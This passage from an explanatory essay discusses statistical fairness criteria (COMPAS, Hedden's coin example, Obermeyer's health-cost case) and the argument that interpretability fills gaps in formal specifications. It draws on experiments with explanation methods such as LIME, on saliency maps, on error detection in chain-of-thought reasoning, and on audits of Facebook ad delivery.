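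Using arrests to measure reoffending would matter most if police caught one group more often than the other. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 people reoffend in both groups, but police arrest 400 of the reoffenders in one group and 300 in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40 and 30 per cent. An auditor would think the fairness criteria had to conflict, although the true base rates are equal. A model calibrated to arrests would also tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending in the group that police catch less often.

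A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious case of this problem in American health care. The models involved, as Jacobs and Wallach describe them, select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The programmes are meant for patients with the greatest need for care, but many of the models predict the cost of care instead. Cost depends on access to care as well as on health, and care for black patients had cost much less than care for white patients with comparable needs. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 per cent of selected patients were black, and black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

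Suppose white patients receive $1,000 of care for each point on a scale of need and black patients receive $700. If the programme admits patients with predicted costs of at least $10,000, a white patient needs a score of 10 to get in, but a black patient needs about 14.3. A model that predicted everyone's costs perfectly would meet the conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues' exception, and would satisfy calibration, equal PPV and equal error rates all at once, with high cost as the outcome. The programme would still turn away black patients who were sicker than some of the white patients it admitted.

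The choice of outcome also affects the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A developer who considers only models that satisfy a fairness formula has fewer to choose from, so the best of them can be at most as accurate as the best model overall. The restriction may not reduce accuracy, since models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in fairness, as the 100 versions of BERT did. Fazelpour (2024) points out in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off bears on people's values only if the formal quantities track those values. A health-care model that became worse at predicting cost could become both fairer and better at finding the patients in most need.

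### Seven facets of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven facets to find such faults before a system harms anyone. Their examples include models that rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores.

| Facet | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the measurements look plausible | COMPAS draws on theories from criminology, so its scores would probably look plausible |
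| Content validity | Whether the measure captures the whole construct and nothing else | Arrest records omit unsolved crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with sound measures of the same construct | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Whether it picks up some other construct | Predicted care costs were strongly correlated with race |
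| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related facts that nobody built into it | The same predicted cost went with different health in black and white patients |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports well-founded hypotheses about the construct | Lower status usually goes with worse health, but rich students with low incomes are an exception if income is the measure of status |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it | Schools that depend on test-based ratings push teachers to teach to the test |

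They treat reliability separately and define it as whether a measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

An ordinary held-out test assesses none of these seven facets, because it only compares predictions with the recorded outcome. A measure can meet a facet partially, and it can do well on one for a bad reason. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that use arrest data, but that agreement would hide the fault the tools share.

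### Disputes about formulas and disputes about values

Someone could apply the same checks to a formula for fairness, but this is difficult because people understand fairness in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Jacobs and Wallach call such a concept an essentially contested construct. The philosopher Richard Arneson, for instance, describes four understandings of equal opportunity, which is only one understanding of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach think that formulas comparing groups could capture at most one or two of the four.

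Jacobs and Wallach separate disagreements about how to measure a given understanding of fairness from disagreements about which understanding to adopt. The argument over ProPublica's cutoff was about measurement. Both cutoffs were used to compare error rates, and the choice between them made little difference to the conclusion. The main dispute was about which understanding of fairness to adopt. Equal positive predictive value ensures that a high-risk rating means the same thing for black and white defendants, while equal error rates ensure that both groups bear mistakes to the same degree. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between these is a choice of values, and that presenting it as mathematics hides it from the people it affects most.

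Another criterion, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar treatment. It avoids comparing groups, but somebody must decide who counts as similar. Two university applicants may have the same physics mark even though one went to a school with no physics teacher. An admissions officer who wants to reward achievement will consider them similar, while one who wants to reward ability may not.

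The COMPAS dispute fits this account well, since the two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about whether the tool was fair. But a dispute about values can also include bad arguments, and some of the proposed formulas may not express a defensible idea of fairness. Statistical parity is the easiest to criticise, because if one group reoffends more often than another, a model that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate it.

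### Hedden's argument from coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, extends this kind of objection to ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers. He describes a plainly fair prediction that violates all ten, and therefore argues that none of them is necessary for a prediction to be fair. The remaining criterion is strict calibration within groups.

Each person in his example receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. The algorithm uses the number on each coin's label as its score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better.

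Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
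| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a prediction unfair. The algorithm is calibrated because a score of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance of heads in either room. Hedden also defends calibration directly, arguing that if the same score were evidence of different chances in different groups, giving people that score would amount to treating them differently because of their group.

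Hedden accepts that a violated criterion may still be evidence that something is wrong, such as a prediction that depends on a stand-in for race. He also says that calibration is probably not enough for fairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. In that case, he thinks it may be better to change the decision or the social conditions behind it than to change the algorithm.

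### Replies to Hedden

Many of the replies to Hedden concern the difference between rooms and real social groups. One obvious difference is that each of Hedden's coins has its own true chance, while a defendant's score comes from the records of other people. Hertweck and three colleagues argued in response that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, and Hertweck (2023) summarises their paper in *People are not coins*. Hedden grants that his case is unrealistic, but points out that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness.

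That defence works against a criterion meant to hold for any two groups, but less well against a narrower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a proposal by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, on which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. The coin algorithm is less accurate in room B, but nobody there is disadvantaged and no improvement is possible, so it passes this test and Hedden's example does not count against the proposal. To apply the test, though, an auditor must judge which groups are disadvantaged and which burdens are reasonable, and cannot read either from a table of errors.

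Other critics doubt that calibration deserves its special status. According to the same article, Lily Hu argued in 2025 that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every group its subjects belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women who score 0.5 reoffend, but that among everyone with that score, 70 per cent of those under 25 reoffend and 30 per cent of the older ones do. The score is then calibrated for men and women but not for young and old. A defender of calibration can require it only for groups that matter socially, but must then specify those groups.

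Calibration is also easy to satisfy carelessly. Suppose a lender studies each applicant from one group closely but gives everyone in another group a score of 0.5 because half of them repay. The scores are calibrated in both groups, yet reliable borrowers in the second group score no higher than unreliable ones. The computational social scientist Sharad Goel likewise argues, in the abstract of his talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions. But he agrees with Hedden about the rival criteria, and adds that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

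A more moderate position treats unequal errors as a reason to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Deborah Hellman, who thinks a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness, and Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025), who take it as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about both groups. Hedden can accept that such evidence exists, but he would say its strength depends on how many people in each group are hard to predict.

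Hedden's argument therefore refutes the claim that equal error rates are always necessary, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Nobody knows each defendant's true chance of reoffending, so an auditor can't tell how much of the gap in error rates came from differences in risk and how much from arrest data or a badly chosen question. The formulas do let people state exactly which inequality they object to and calculate the trade-offs of removing it.

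### Fairness in language models

The same criteria apply to a language model when someone uses it to sort people. If an employer has a model pick out promising job applicants and later learns how well they perform, the employer can compare positive predictive values between groups, but usually can't calculate error rates because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

Most language model output has no later outcome to serve as Y. Suppose a developer asks a model for 1,000 short stories about a nurse. She could want half the nurses to be men, or the share of men to match the real profession. The first resembles statistical parity and the second is closer to accuracy, and she has to choose between them before she can count errors. Matching reality may not satisfy everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls"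 returned largely pornography. Some scholars consider such results unfair even if they reflect a real statistical difference.

Benchmarks such as BBQ avoid the missing outcome by asking questions with a fixed right answer. But Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this counts against BBQ's discriminant validity. The weak agreement among bias tests also raises doubts about their convergent validity.

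Tests for bias may disagree because they measure different things that people call bias, such as relying on a stereotype, refusing to help one group more often, or writing about a group with contempt. If so, better questions will not make the tests agree. A model could improve on one of these measures and get worse on another, so developers would have to report them separately. Combining them into one score would require deciding how much each matters.

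## The argument from incompleteness to explanation

An employer can publish a hiring model's accuracy and its error rates for men and women, and a rejected applicant may still ask how the model reached its decision. Lipton infers from such requests that people presumably want something the published scores do not measure. Lipton thinks interpretations serve goals that people consider important but struggle to express as a formula.

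Some requests for explanation fit this argument well. Lipton compares a model to an academic advisor whose student asks where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student can't combine the advice with what she knows. She wants to learn something she couldn't learn from knowing how often the advisor had been right.

Some people ask for explanations because they feel more at ease with a model they understand, and some institutions ask because they distrust any new method. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that people usually demand an explanation when they have reason to suspect a mistake. If a driverless car veers off an empty road, everyone agrees that it should not have, so no criterion is missing from the specification, but people still want to know the cause and who is to blame. A request for an explanation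 is therefore evidence of a gap in the formal problem, but it doesn't prove that there is one or that an explanation would close it.

### The argument in four steps

Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the gap and argue towards explanation. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Some criteria that matter, such as safety and fairness, cannot be completely stated.
2. Developers can neither optimise a model for an unstated criterion nor score the model on it.
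3. A person who sees the model's reasoning can judge it against that criterion.
4. Explanations can therefore reveal the effects of whatever the formal problem leaves out.

For example, in the pneumonia project, held-out tests could not expose the asthma fault, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could recognise the fault without having written a rule about asthma beforehand.

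The first step is that people cannot state some requirements in full, but the argument holds even if they merely have not done so. The asthma pattern, for example, was easy to describe and remove once someone had noticed it. Fairness is a better candidate for something people cannot state in full, since they disagree about what it requires.

Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude only that explanations are "one of ways" to make the effects of a gap visible. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the need for interpretability stems from incompleteness. To establish that, they would have to show that nothing else could reveal the same effects. Doshi-Velez and colleagues do compare explanation with two alternatives.

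| Method | Where it works best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | People can fully formalise both the problem and the solution | Encryption |
| Statistical evidence | People can fully formalise the outcomes, and can wait for some bad ones to happen | Counting safety incidents with an automatic landing system |
| Explanation | The problem is incompletely specified, and the inputs may contain errors | Finding out why a lender refused a loan |

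The boundaries in the table are not sharp. Nobody has fully specified what counts as discrimination, which would be a reason to use explanation, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some kinds of discrimination may show up only in statistics.

### Scoring what nobody has fully stated

People can score an unstated criterion by judging a model's outputs one at a time, so the claim that nobody can optimise or score one is too strong. Developers rely on such judgments when they train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. The raters need neither a formula nor an explanation of how the model works. But they can miss patterns that appear only across many outputs. A rater would have no reason to object to one story about a female nurse, even if the model had written 1,000 stories about nurses and made the nurse a woman in all of them.

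Developers can also formalise part of a criterion. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that researchers have done this for fairness and privacy. Lipton expects richer loss functions to narrow the gap between formal and real objectives for some problems. The pneumonia project's 30-to-1 penalty for missed deaths was a simple example.

Another option is to build a property into the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, give the example of a credit model that never lowers an applicant's score because of a higher income. If f is the score, i is income and z is everything else about the applicant, the developer requires that

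f(i + d, z) ≥ f(i, z) for every d > 0

A lender can guarantee this without defining fairness. A hospital could similarly require that asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk, but only after someone had thought of asthma. Measurement is limited in the same way because, as Kim and Doshi-Velez point out, people must generally decide in advance what data to collect. A lender that records only race, sex and age won't discover that its model serves some other group badly.

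They think inspecting a model can reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In their example, a developer checks a model that detects cash machines in photographs and finds that it responds to the person standing in front of the machine. Nobody had written a test for that fault because nobody had imagined it. If explanations can reliably reveal such faults, they add a way to find unanticipated problems that partial formulas and planned measurements lack.

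### What a person needs to judge the reasoning

A person can judge a model's reasoning from an explanation only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Lipton describes a model that explains the moves of a game-playing program. Researchers trained this model to imitate human players' explanations, so it may give a sensible reason for a move that the program made on some other basis. People also give plausible reasons that differ from their real ones. Lipton cites reporting that admissions officers' talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

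Faithfulness is also in tension with simplicity. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) note in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, an image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations per image. A list of all those operations would be a complete explanation but too long for anyone to use, while a short, usable summary may omit the part that contains the fault. People tend to rate simple explanations more highly, so judging explanations by these ratings encourages developers to build systems that persuade people without informing them. Gilpin and colleagues want explanations to come at several levels of detail, so that users can trade simplicity for accuracy.

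People may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. Kim and Doshi-Velez note that many methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one that guessed at random. They think researchers overlooked this partly because the maps highlighted what people expected to see.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know how the data arose. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to correct for it. Suppose that

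reading = 100 + age/2 + excess

and that only the excess affects the risk of disease. A 30-year-old with an excess of 10 has a reading of 125, and a 70-year-old with the same excess has a reading of 145. They are at equal risk, and the model can find this out by calculating

excess = reading − 100 − age/2

An auditor who sees that the model gives age a weight of −½ may conclude that it discriminates by age and ask the developer to remove the feature. The model would then rely only on the readings and rate the older patient as sicker. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues report that many popular explanation methods give importance to such variables. Simple models, including additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, can mislead people in the same way.

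The doctors could interpret the asthma term correctly because they already knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients. People also have to notice the relevant part of a model. The researchers in the 1990s could read their models but still missed similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

Finally, the person's own standard has to be sound. A loan officer who wrongly believes that self-employed people are unreliable will approve of a model that penalises them. An expert may also reject a correct explanation if the model has found a real pattern that people don't yet know about. Others can criticise a written standard, but they may not challenge an unwritten one until two judges disagree. Explanation therefore gives a person who may already know the missing part of the specification a chance to apply it, but doesn't supply that part itself.

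### The regress objection

Developers turn to explanation because they can't fully define or measure some other criterion. But researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability either, so developers may only be replacing one unmeasured quantity with another.

Lipton's survey of the field supports this objection. He found that researchers used "interpretability" for several different properties. One person may call a model interpretable because she can work through the whole calculation herself, and another because he understands what each part means. These properties don't always occur together. A linear model with thousands of features may have a clear meaning for every weight, yet be harder to work through than a small neural network. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that evaluations of interpretability have largely relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

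Haufe and colleagues find the same problem in individual methods. LIME, for example, explains a complicated model's prediction for one case by fitting a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near that case. LIME's creators did not define which features it should highlight, so its output serves as the definition of an important feature. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly observe that methods across the field typically optimise narrow technical objectives, while researchers claim broad and often underspecified uses for them.

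Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, so a company that has to justify the decision can choose the explanation that suits it. Measures of explanation quality also rank methods differently, and a developer can pick a measure on which its own method does well.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, state that need as a formal problem and only then design a method. One of their requirements, for methods meant to find features related to an outcome y, is that

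if feature xⱼ gets non-zero importance, then xⱼ and y are statistically associated

Researchers can test whether a method gives importance only to informative features on artificial data, where they know which features those are. LIME and many other popular methods fail in general because they give importance to suppressor variables, though some newer methods meet the requirement under stated conditions. Such a formal requirement makes part of the problem measurable, but Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can readily prove it matches what users wanted. They recommend seeking consensus among people from different disciplines and professions.

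A better reply is that researchers can test whether explanations work without a general definition of interpretability. A manufacturer can test a metal detector by burying coins, without defining everything worth finding. Likewise, a researcher can plant a known fault in a model and count how many people find it with and without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose judging explanations by such results, including whether people identify more errors. Lipton asks researchers who explain a model's predictions after the fact to state a clear objective and show that the explanation achieves it.

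Faithfulness is at least partly measurable too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat an explanation of a prediction as a simple rule e that should agree with the model f, both on the case x and on slightly altered versions of it. An auditor can calculate

agreement = share of cases x′ near x for which e(x′) = f(x′)

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was below £20,000. To test this explanation, an auditor makes 100 slightly altered copies of her application and compares the model's decisions with those the £20,000 rule would give. If they match on 92 copies, the agreement is 92 per cent, and the other eight show where the explanation fails. A regulator could set a minimum for this figure. High agreement shows that the rule and the model usually give the same answers to similar applications, but it doesn't prove that the model reaches them in the same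 way.

This reply answers most of the objection, because it replaces a vague quantity with two that researchers can measure. But researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and explanations were meant to help with faults that nobody had thought of. Success with planted faults is evidence that people will find unknown ones, but the evidence is weaker the less the two kinds of fault have in common.

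### The two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs to be interpretable. They exempt systems whose unacceptable results have no significant consequences, and systems for problems that have been studied so well, and tested so thoroughly in real use, that people trust the system even though it is imperfect. Their examples are postal code sorting, aircraft collision avoidance and ad servers, which choose the ads people see. They do not say which exemption applies to each example. Collision avoidance must qualify because it is well studied and tested, since a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Ad servers presumably qualify because a badly chosen ad does little harm.

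Medicine has a similar exemption for a good track record. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors do not, because they are less likely to make errors and their time is worth more. However, a track record reveals a gap in the specification only if people notice the failures. They will notice if two aircraft collide, but if a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home, somebody would have had to connect the later deaths with the model's advice.

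The exemption for low stakes is harder to apply safely. To conclude that a system's mistakes don't matter, a developer must know what counts as a mistake and who would suffer from it. When the problem is incompletely specified, she may know neither. She may also judge the stakes of each decision separately and overlook the combined effect of millions of them.

### Who sees job and housing ads

Facebook's ad server shows how this can happen. An advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks on a link. Whenever Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction, and the ad with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the bid with Facebook's estimates of how well the ad performs and how relevant it is to the user. In 2019 the American government accused Facebook of enabling housing discrimination, and Facebook replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery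 system played a part.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) looked for such evidence by buying ads on Facebook. They spent more than $8,500 and had no access to the company's internal systems. In one experiment, they advertised 11 kinds of job, with five images for each. All the ads ran at the same time, for the same audience and with the same bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers.

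Facebook reported the gender of the people it reached but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of areas and black voters from another. They then inferred people's race from Facebook's reports of where they saw each ad. About 10 per cent of the ads went to people outside those areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

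In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 per cent black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51 per cent to more than 72 per cent black.

To investigate the cause, the researchers also made pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the ads could go to anyone in the United States, the audience was about 58 per cent men for the "male" squares and about 44 per cent men for the "female" ones. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically and predicting who would be interested. Budget had a separate effect. The audience for the same ad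 was more than 55 per cent men on a very low budget and less than 45 per cent men on a high one, which fits the idea that other advertisers bid more for women's attention.

Ali and colleagues stress that their results describe their own ads, not job or housing ads in general. A skewed audience also does not prove illegal discrimination, because people may differ in their interests or qualifications. The Swaddle's *Men, Women See Different Job Listings on Facebook Due to Algorithm Bias* reports that a later University of Southern California study found a gender skew beyond what differences in qualifications could legally justify.

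Ad servers therefore do not belong on a list of systems whose mistakes hardly matter, at least when they deliver ads for jobs and housing. Kim and Doshi-Velez seem to have moved away from placing them there by 2021, when they named targeted news and ads as areas where the public had not yet agreed on what to allow, which is close to describing an incompletely specified problem.

The case only partly supports the argument for explanation. Facebook already offered users explanations of why they saw particular ads, but earlier research cited by Ali and colleagues had found these incomplete and sometimes misleading. Better explanations would not have helped much, because a woman who never sees an ad for a lumber job would not know to ask about it. Ali and colleagues found the skew by comparing audiences, and they had to decide beforehand to look at gender and race.

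However, their experiments did produce a kind of explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues require an explanation to show how much a particular input influenced the output, and the transparent pictures did that for images. Statistics exposed the problem, and explaining its cause then helped to show who was responsible. American law sometimes follows the same order. In employment and housing cases, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain them.

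Regulators have since tried to specify part of what fair delivery requires. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta, Facebook's parent company, introduced a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced these disparities. But the settlement measures disparities in impressions, the number of times an ad appears, rather than in the number of people who see it. If 1,000 men see an ad once and 250 women see it four times, the impressions are equal although four times as many men have learned about the home.

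The settlement also lets Meta reduce a disparity by showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group, without reaching anyone new in the other group. In the evaluators' experiments, Meta's system raised the cost of reaching each person. An alternative the evaluators designed reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

The settlement covered housing ads in the United States, and the dispute over job ads has continued elsewhere. In October 2026 the Turkish news agency Anadolu interviewed Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, for *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. She said the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had confirmed in a decision that Meta discriminates by gender when it shows job ads. The evidence she described again came from outside the company, this time from the campaign group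 Global Witness. The group had paid to run real job listings on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender.

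## Whether explanations help people find faults

Researchers found the skew in Facebook's job ads by counting who saw them. To test whether explanations also help people find faults, researchers can plant a fault in a model and record whether people shown its explanations notice the fault.

Whether explanations help people find faults depends largely on what those people already know. A radiologist who has heard that a model may be relying on the hospital's name in the X-rays can check its explanations for this. A colleague who hasn't heard this has to notice the name herself and realise that it shouldn't matter. Only the colleague's success would support the argument from incompleteness, because people who already know which fault to look for can usually write a test for it.

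### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task or part of it. Researchers might give doctors explanations and check their diagnoses, or give students automatic homework hints and see whether they do better on a later test. A good result is strong evidence that the explanations help with that task. But experts' time is expensive, and findings about what helps students may not apply much to doctors.

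*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own and 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction. When they also had a saliency map highlighting the regions behind the prediction, they reached 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not statistically significant. If the researchers had not tested the prediction alone, they might have credited the explanations with the whole six-point gain.

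In a human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Researchers can recruit many people cheaply and control conditions such as time pressure. The results show whether people understand the explanation, but not whether understanding it improves real decisions.

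A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) tests its method, LIME, partly in this way. The researchers trained simple models that used at most 10 features for any one prediction, so they knew which features mattered. LIME's explanations included more than 90 per cent of those features. This is evidence that LIME is faithful to models simple enough to check, but it doesn't show that anyone reading the explanations would notice a feature the model shouldn't use.

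Ribeiro and colleagues also used simulated users, which were programmed to distrust the features that the researchers had marked as untrustworthy. These simulations have the faults specified in advance and never miss anything in an explanation, so they can't show how a person would deal with an unexpected fault.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most suitable once experiments with people have shown that a type of model is understandable. To find out which cheap tests predict results in real applications, they imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Each cell would need an experiment in a real application, so the table would be expensive to fill.

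### When a cheap test gives the wrong answer

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with the decision it was supposed to represent. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

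In the simplified task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 65 other people judged the meals for themselves with the help of the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
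| Real task: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the simplified task would have found no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. Running the real task but asking only for preferences would have led the researcher to choose the ingredient lists, which were worse at helping people reject bad advice. The pictures of similar plates could make a mistake easy to see. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a participant could compare the churros with the pictures of fries.

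Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people behave differently in the two tasks because predicting the AI's answer forces them to study the explanation, while they can ignore it when judging a meal. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the simplified task. This fits the researchers' account, but 11 people are too few to establish it.

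The explanations helped overall. People who saw them were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw only recommendations and 46 per cent for those without the AI. But people could have scored 75 per cent by always following the AI.

### Faults people know to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied faults in the models themselves by training image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

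They then checked that each faulty model really used its cue. They took images without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = P(model now predicts the class that goes with the cue)

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

For their experiment with people, they recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible irrelevant cues and did not warn the other. Some participants saw only predictions, and the rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

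- a saliency map
- the training images that had most influenced the prediction
- a concept score, which measures how much the prediction depends on a concept that a person has named, such as stripes

Among the people who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cues were visible. People can therefore miss a fault even when they are looking for it. For instance, a saliency map can highlight the background of a photograph without showing that the model is responding to its blurriness. In a separate analysis without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps could also give false alarms by suggesting that a sound model relied on a cue.

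Many people now get a different kind of explanation from language models, which can write out their reasoning step by step in a "chain of thought". Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in such text. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict. The researchers checked the original reasoning for errors, then introduced errors into some versions by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

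Some readers will report errors in anything, so a useful measure subtracts false alarms:

net detection = P(reports an error | error present) − P(reports an error | no error)

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Net detection |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 points |

To notice a missing step, readers have to know what should be there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. Confident wording made people less critical. They reported errors in 40.5 per cent of explanations with words such as "definitely", compared with 47.0 per cent of those with neutral wording. People who missed an error gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 it received for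 sound reasoning, while people who noticed one gave it 1.99.

Park and colleagues also had AI models check the reasoning, and missing steps were the hardest errors for them to detect too. Their detection rate depended heavily on whether the instructions said what kinds of error to look for, even though a program doesn't get tired or skim. With a general instruction to look for errors, a checker caught 31 per cent of the missing steps. With a list of error types it caught 79 per cent, and in both cases it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound explanations. When told specifically to look for missing steps, it caught 90 per cent but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

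These results concern errors in the text, which may not be faithful to what the model computes.

### Faults nobody mentioned

In the best-known case of explanations helping people find a fault they hadn't been told about, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call an animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They then showed the students the same pictures with explanations from LIME.

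| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so this experiment is relevant to the argument from incompleteness. But the conditions made the fault easier to find. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, the researchers asked them how the classifier told the animals apart, and nearly half had thought of snow before seeing an explanation. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the pictures a second time. The experiment did not include a good classifier, so it could not measure the false alarm rate, and the explanations might have lowered trust in a good model too.

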